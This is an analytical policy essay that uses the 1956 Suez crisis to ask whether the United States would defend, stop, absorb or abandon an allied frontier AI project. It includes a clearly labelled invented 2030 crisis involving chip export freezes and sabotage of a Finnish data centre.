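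The United States has changed its mind about an ally's independent weapons before. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, called small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". France continued its programme, and by 1974 Washington could do little about the French bomb except make use of it. In the Ottawa declaration that year, NATO, including the United States, accepted that the British and French forces strengthened the alliance's deterrence.

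An allied AI project could be useful in a similar way. If China or Russia wanted to stop the West from developing superintelligence, it would have to disable computers in several countries and risk conflict with all of them. A second group of strong laboratories might also find security flaws that the Americans had missed. Roytburg reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open models. A good European or Korean alternative could therefore win over governments that do not want to depend on American companies.

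Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a world in which several "responsible states" have powerful AI to one in which a single state has a monopoly. An ally that wanted to stay roughly level with the leaders, and let them inspect its work, would fit that preference better than an American attempt to win outright. They also urge countries to build chip factories at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut the West off from most of its advanced chips.

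But Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the best protection against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, and he did not mention allied ones. Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins" also makes a strong second project look like competition.

The material case for the United States to welcome an ally's project depends on what the ally would add. While advanced chips are scarce, selling 3 million of them to a European coalition would mostly move computing power across the Atlantic. The West would gain capacity only if the ally brought something American laboratories lacked, such as spare electricity or new chip factories. The United States could get those benefits without an independent allied model by letting American companies build in the ally's territory. An ally that accepted this would have a much better chance of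 getting the chips, but it would still depend on the United States for its AI.

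## Would a patron abandon an ally's frontier AI project?

If 1956 is any guide, the United States would be fairly willing to abandon an ally's AI project but very unwilling to let a rival attack the ally's territory. Eisenhower could treat British forces in Egypt differently from London because they were more than two thousand miles apart. An AI project would be on the ally's own territory, so a president who wanted to abandon a Finnish project, for example, but still protect Finland would in effect have to tell a rival which Finnish buildings it could attack.

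Hardly anyone has written about whether Washington would defend an ally's frontier AI project. Writing on middle powers and AI mostly covers cost, access and American pressure. The comparison with Suez is therefore inference, as are the judgements about what a president would do.

### The patron's five choices

A patron whose ally came close to the frontier against its wishes could:

- defend the project, by promising to respond to any attack on its data centres or networks
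- stop the project before a rival acts, by withholding chips, models or other help until the ally gives way
- stand aside while a rival sabotages it
- absorb it into a joint programme that the patron leads
- condemn it but still deter attacks on the ally's territory

Eisenhower stopped the operation in Egypt by withholding dollars and oil, and he had an American general warn Moscow against attacking Western Europe. Suez is therefore a precedent for stopping an ally's venture, and for condemning it while protecting the ally. Eisenhower never had to decide whether to stand aside during a Soviet attack, because none came. He had no reason to defend or take over an invasion he wanted to end.

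Leicht expects Washington to try to stop an allied project. In an interview with Reed (2026), he agreed that one would extremely antagonise the Americans. He thought they might retaliate by cutting intelligence cooperation or pressuring Europe over Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy could prevent this. Washington might not need to go that far if it could persuade allied governments to delay. Leicht expects the project's cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months they wait to start, so a year's delay could raise the cost of a $500 billion project to $700 billion.

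The United States already asks its partners for some exclusivity. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express in August, described a draft State Department letter to 35 governments. The letter said membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It was aimed at a rival organisation that China had launched in July, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would be sent. But an American official who disliked a European frontier project could use the same wording against it.

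Defending the project would go beyond anything Washington has promised its own companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap and recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals an American model or attacks American AI infrastructure. Officials would follow a detailed, mostly secret plan, and a shorter, vaguer public statement would warn adversaries. If American companies don't have such a guarantee yet, an ally is unlikely to get one for a project that competes with them.

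Absorbing the project may be the friendliest choice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a detailed proposal for something similar, a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Allies could raise concerns and leave whenever they liked, but they would have to leave the computers behind. An ally that wanted its own project because it distrusted Washington would gain little by moving it to America. Washington might hesitate too, because including allies could make espionage and sabotage easier, as the proposal acknowledges.

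In 1943 Britain merged most of its atomic bomb work into the American Manhattan Project, but Congress stopped the sharing soon after the war. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026) compares the wartime project with the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's plan to open federal supercomputers to AI work. The order that set up the mission gives American companies detailed rules for access, but has only one vague sentence on working with security partners "to the extent appropriate".

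Washington would find a joint programme more attractive if it needed somewhere to build. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places for data centres, mainly because projects there move fastest. With a one-year delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind countries including Finland and Canada. But joint clusters in those countries would be new property for Washington to protect, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that the United States could end up with additional commitments to defend such sites if too many of its training clusters were abroad.

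Standing aside is the easiest choice for a patron to make without admitting it. The patron might fail to pass on a warning, decline to say who was responsible for an attack, or keep evidence from the public. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* notes that the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. An ally that relied on such images would struggle to prove who had attacked it if they were withheld.

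### An invented crisis in 2030

In this invented scenario, the EU, Canada and Australia start a project in 2028 like the one Leicht describes. Its largest data centre is in Finland, a NATO member without nuclear weapons. By 2030 the United States and China are negotiating a treaty under which neither would let AI systems run AI research by themselves.

On 14 January 2030, the coalition tells Washington that its best model is three months behind the American leaders. From June, its AI agents will do most of the research for the next one. Judging by Suez, Washington will object privately without stating a penalty, as Eisenhower did in his letters to Eden. A clear threat would be more likely if the White House, Congress and the American laboratories all thought the project harmful. Unlike Eden, the coalition has been open about its plans, which should spare it some anger. But Eisenhower opposed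 the use of force long before he discovered that Eden had deceived him, so openness would not necessarily win American consent.

**4 March.** China warns Finland that it will not tolerate the June research, and Chinese negotiators ask the Americans to help stop it. In 1956 the White House called Bulganin's offer of joint action unthinkable, so the precedent suggests another refusal. But Eisenhower had little to lose by refusing, while this president could lose a treaty. The closer the treaty is to signature, the less reliable that prediction is. The president could also refuse joint action but put pressure on the coalition separately, which might satisfy China just as well.

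**2 April.** The Commerce Department stops processing export licences for the coalition's last 600,000 chips. An American laboratory postpones the coalition's access to its newest agents. Officials tell the coalition that both will go ahead once it cancels the June research. This is very close to what happened in November 1956. If Suez is a guide, the coalition will first offer something less, perhaps a two-month delay, just as Britain offered a ceasefire while hoping to keep its troops in Egypt. The American pressure could easily fail, though, because the coalition already has 2.4 million of the 3 million chips it planned to buy.

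**9 May.** Training runs in Finland keep failing. Engineers discover that someone has altered the cooling control software. American intelligence agencies think China is responsible but wait nine days to tell the Finns. Suez is little help here because Washington did not have to respond to a covert Soviet attack on its allies during that crisis. The United States would most likely stand aside for a while without ever deciding to.

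A more recent case suggests the response would be limited. After Iranian hackers disrupted the Albanian government's computer systems in 2022, the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but chose not to. In Finland's case, Washington might sanction a few Chinese officials, unless it was worried about the treaty talks. Finland could expect a much stronger response if the sabotage killed people, or if the building also housed an American company's servers.

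On 3 June, drones launched from a cargo ship in the Baltic destroy the data centre's transformers and kill nine workers. If Suez is a guide, Washington will now firmly warn against any further attack, even while the chip licences remain frozen. In 1956 it put its bombers on higher alert for war with the Soviet Union while still withholding oil from Britain. The North Atlantic Treaty obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", so the president could send air defences and impose sanctions without ordering any strikes.

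The prediction would be weaker if nobody could prove who owned the drones. It would be weaker still if American officials had told China in the spring that they wouldn't protect the site. Nothing like that is known to have happened in 1956.

On 28 June, the coalition suspends its automated research and asks what it will get in return. Humphrey answered that question in one meeting in 1956, but an American president in 2030 would find it much harder to answer and would also want proof that the research had stopped.

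### Where the comparison breaks down

The location of the project matters most. British troops in Egypt were outside the area covered by the North Atlantic Treaty, whereas a data centre in Finland, Germany or Canada is inside it. If Washington stood aside during an armed attack there, it would break the promise it upheld in 1956, and its opposition to the project would not excuse it.

Some sites would have less protection. Ireland and Austria belong to the EU but not to NATO, and Australia has a separate and more loosely worded treaty with the United States. Leicht wants the project spread across several cities, partly so that it doesn't depend too heavily on one country. But a rival might then target the site where the American promise was weakest.

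On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Iran was responding to an American military operation, so the episode shows that a state will attack a data centre during a war. It is weak evidence of what a state would do in peacetime, or of how Washington would react if the victim were a NATO ally.

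A rival would also claim to be defending itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that sabotaging it can be a proportionate response. If American officials had used this argument to justify plans to sabotage Chinese data centres, they would find it awkward to call the same act against Finland unprovoked aggression. They could still defend Finland, because the treaty doesn't require an ally to be blameless, but a reluctant president could use the argument as an excuse not to.

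Washington would also have less legal cover for pressuring an ally than it had in 1956. Britain had attacked Egypt, and the UN General Assembly had called on it to withdraw, whereas building a data centre breaks no law. Without an international rule against automated AI research, the United States would be punishing an ally for doing what American laboratories also do.

The ally's compliance would also be hard to verify. UN troops at Port Said could watch the British and French board their ships. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre had shut down, but a copy of the model might be running elsewhere, and the engineers would still know how to build another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware controls as a partial solution, to help states assure each other that their AI development won't undermine nuclear deterrents or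 threaten other countries' sovereignty. Such controls might work for chips that had them from the beginning, but they could not recall a model that someone had copied onto other machines before the agreement.

Sabotage has the same weakness. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a quantitative model in which even extensive attacks on computing power delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence by only a handful of years. An ally would have fewer spare computers than either superpower, so the damage might last longer, but its researchers would keep their knowledge. A patron might therefore have to stop an AI project more than once, as the United States did with Taiwan's nuclear programme, whereas the Suez operation ended when the troops withdrew.

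The attacker's identity was never in doubt at Suez once the bombing started, but a covert attack on an AI project might go unrecognised for months. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the threat of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who carried it out. Deniability also suits a patron that would rather not respond. If the ally relies on American intelligence to identify the attacker, Washington decides whether the evidence is strong enough to trigger its own promise.

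### What would the ally get for stopping?

Britain's reward for withdrawing from Suez came quickly, was hard for the United States to take back, and solved Britain's most urgent problem, the shortage of dollars. An ally that gave up a frontier project would lose its independence in AI, which Washington can't supply the way it supplied dollars.

The United States could offer an ally guaranteed access to American models in exchange for dismantling its own project, but that guarantee would depend on the next president and perhaps on the next security scare. The order of June 2026 cut off every foreign user's access to Fable within hours. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues that allies won't adopt American AI if the government keeps restricting it without warning. They would be even more reluctant to give up their own projects for it.

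Chips would be a more convincing reward, since Washington could not switch off ordinary chips once the ally had them. For the same reason, Washington would be more reluctant to give chips than any other reward. An ally with another million chips could restart the project after the next election. Hardware controls might let the chips run existing models but not train a new frontier one, although the ally would then want to know who could change the settings.

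The ally and its patron would also struggle to agree on who acts first. If the ally deletes every copy of its model, the loss is permanent, but the patron can change its mind the following year. Washington ended its defence treaty with Taiwan despite Taiwan's nuclear promises. A sensible ally would therefore ask for its chips before deleting the model, and a sensible patron would ask for the reverse. They might exchange chips for deletion in stages, much as Washington released oil and then dollars while Britain moved towards withdrawal.

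Allies that foresaw these difficulties might decide not to start. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises middle powers against frontier development because they probably couldn't catch up, and suggests that they support the United States against China and demand access to American AI in return. Chatham House similarly thinks that full alignment with one superpower, in exchange for access, preferential treatment and security, is the most coherent strategy for many middle powers. An ally that had rejected that bargain could expect Washington to remind it that it relies on American protection.

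ECFR's *Capability club* takes the opposite view, arguing that the EU should organise middle powers to share the cost of frontier AI because a superpower may use their dependence to coerce them. It notes that the United States demanded trade and regulatory concessions from Britain despite their special relationship. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the EU 5 per cent. It predicts that states without frontier models will have to choose between dependency and weakness. Governments that see their position this way may find any American reward inadequate.

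### The case for abandoning the project

A coalition of allied governments would decide how fast to automate its research and which Chinese warnings to ignore, and the United States, as their patron, might have to fight if they misjudged. Eisenhower faced the same problem in November 1956, but he knew that the danger would end when the troops left Egypt. A frontier project could provoke one crisis after another for years.

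Protection could also make the ally bolder. A government that expects American missiles to defend its data centre has less reason to slow down when China objects. In the 1949 treaty, the United States promised to defend its allies' territory, but not to support every project they might put there. An ally that insists on building something a nuclear power considers a threat to its own survival is asking for more than the treaty was meant to cover.

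The United States would also have its own reasons to want the project stopped, including the risk of the coalition losing control of its AI. And if a treaty with China could slow a dangerous race between the superpowers, a president might reasonably value the treaty more than a European model that was three months behind.

The best answer to the entrapment argument is that refusing to protect the project might make war more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected site has a 20 per cent chance of being struck, and that one strike in ten leads to war between the superpowers. The risk of war is then 2 per cent. If an American guarantee reduced the chance of a strike to 5 per cent, the risk of war would fall to 1.5 per cent, even if three strikes in ten then led to war.

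With those figures, the guarantee has to cut the chance of a strike by about two-thirds to keep the risk of war from rising. If it only halves that chance, the risk of war rises to 3 per cent. The risk would rise further if the guarantee encouraged the ally to take more chances. So the entrapment argument is strong when the rival fears for its survival and will strike anyway, but weak when the rival is testing how much it can get away with. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. A guarantee to Finland would do little to deter a government in that position.

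A patron that stood aside might still be drawn into the conflict. Finland could shoot back, ask the rest of NATO for help, or launch its own cyberattack on a Chinese data centre. The United States would then face much the same decision, with less influence over what its ally did.

### The case for protecting it

If the strike succeeded, the rival would learn that it could warn an American ally to stop doing something, attack when the ally refused, and face nothing worse than sanctions. The rival could then do the same over a port, or over the Taiwanese chip factories that American laboratories depend on.

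Other allies would learn from it too. Japan, South Korea and Poland have never been sure which attacks the United States would respond to. In *How a US “Suez Moment” Could Hollow the US Alliance System*, Nemeth quotes a British air force officer who thinks that if American military dominance visibly disappeared, "Every capital will re-price its risk". Allies might react similarly if the United States chose not to answer a strike when it could have.

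Those allies might also build more AI of their own. CNAS (2026) describes many national AI programmes as a hedge against American restrictions and against having their dependence used as leverage. Letting China destroy the most ambitious of these programmes would confirm that the hedge was necessary. Some allies might instead look to Beijing. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that middle powers be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses them adequate access to AI. That is far outside current politics, as the post notes, but Eisenhower never had to worry that Britain would join the Soviet side.

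The United States also has a narrower military reason to protect an ally's infrastructure. CFR points out that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications. A data centre may share its electricity supply with such a base, so abandoning that infrastructure could weaken American forces.

Suez itself is the best reply to all this. The United States publicly humiliated Britain and France, its two most important European allies, and NATO survived. Allies understood that the United States could oppose an invasion of Egypt and still defend Western Europe. They might also accept that an ally which ignored repeated American warnings about an AI project had knowingly risked losing American support. France did conclude from Suez that it could not rely on the United States, but it took ten years to leave NATO's integrated command.

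Nemeth's theory also gives the reply some support. He thinks allies can partly recover from doubts about American leaders, because a friendlier president may follow, but that doubts about whether the United States has the military strength to protect them are harder to repair. Abandoning an AI project would be a political choice, so on his account its effects might fade, provided the allies believed the United States could have defended the project.

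But that reply depends on separating the project from the ally's territory, and a drone strike on a data centre is an attack on both. Allies might forgive Washington for doing little about corrupted cooling software. Washington would find it much harder to explain the deaths of nine workers in a NATO country as the result of an unwise technology policy. Once people have died, defending the ally's territory means defending the data centre, whatever the president thinks of it.

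An American president who dislikes the project therefore has a strong reason to stop it early. In the invented crisis, Washington could freeze chip licences in April and present this as its own policy. If it waited until after the June strike, the same freeze would look like help for the attacker. Eisenhower had an advantage because he had opposed the use of force since July, so nobody could plausibly say that Bulganin's letters had changed his mind.
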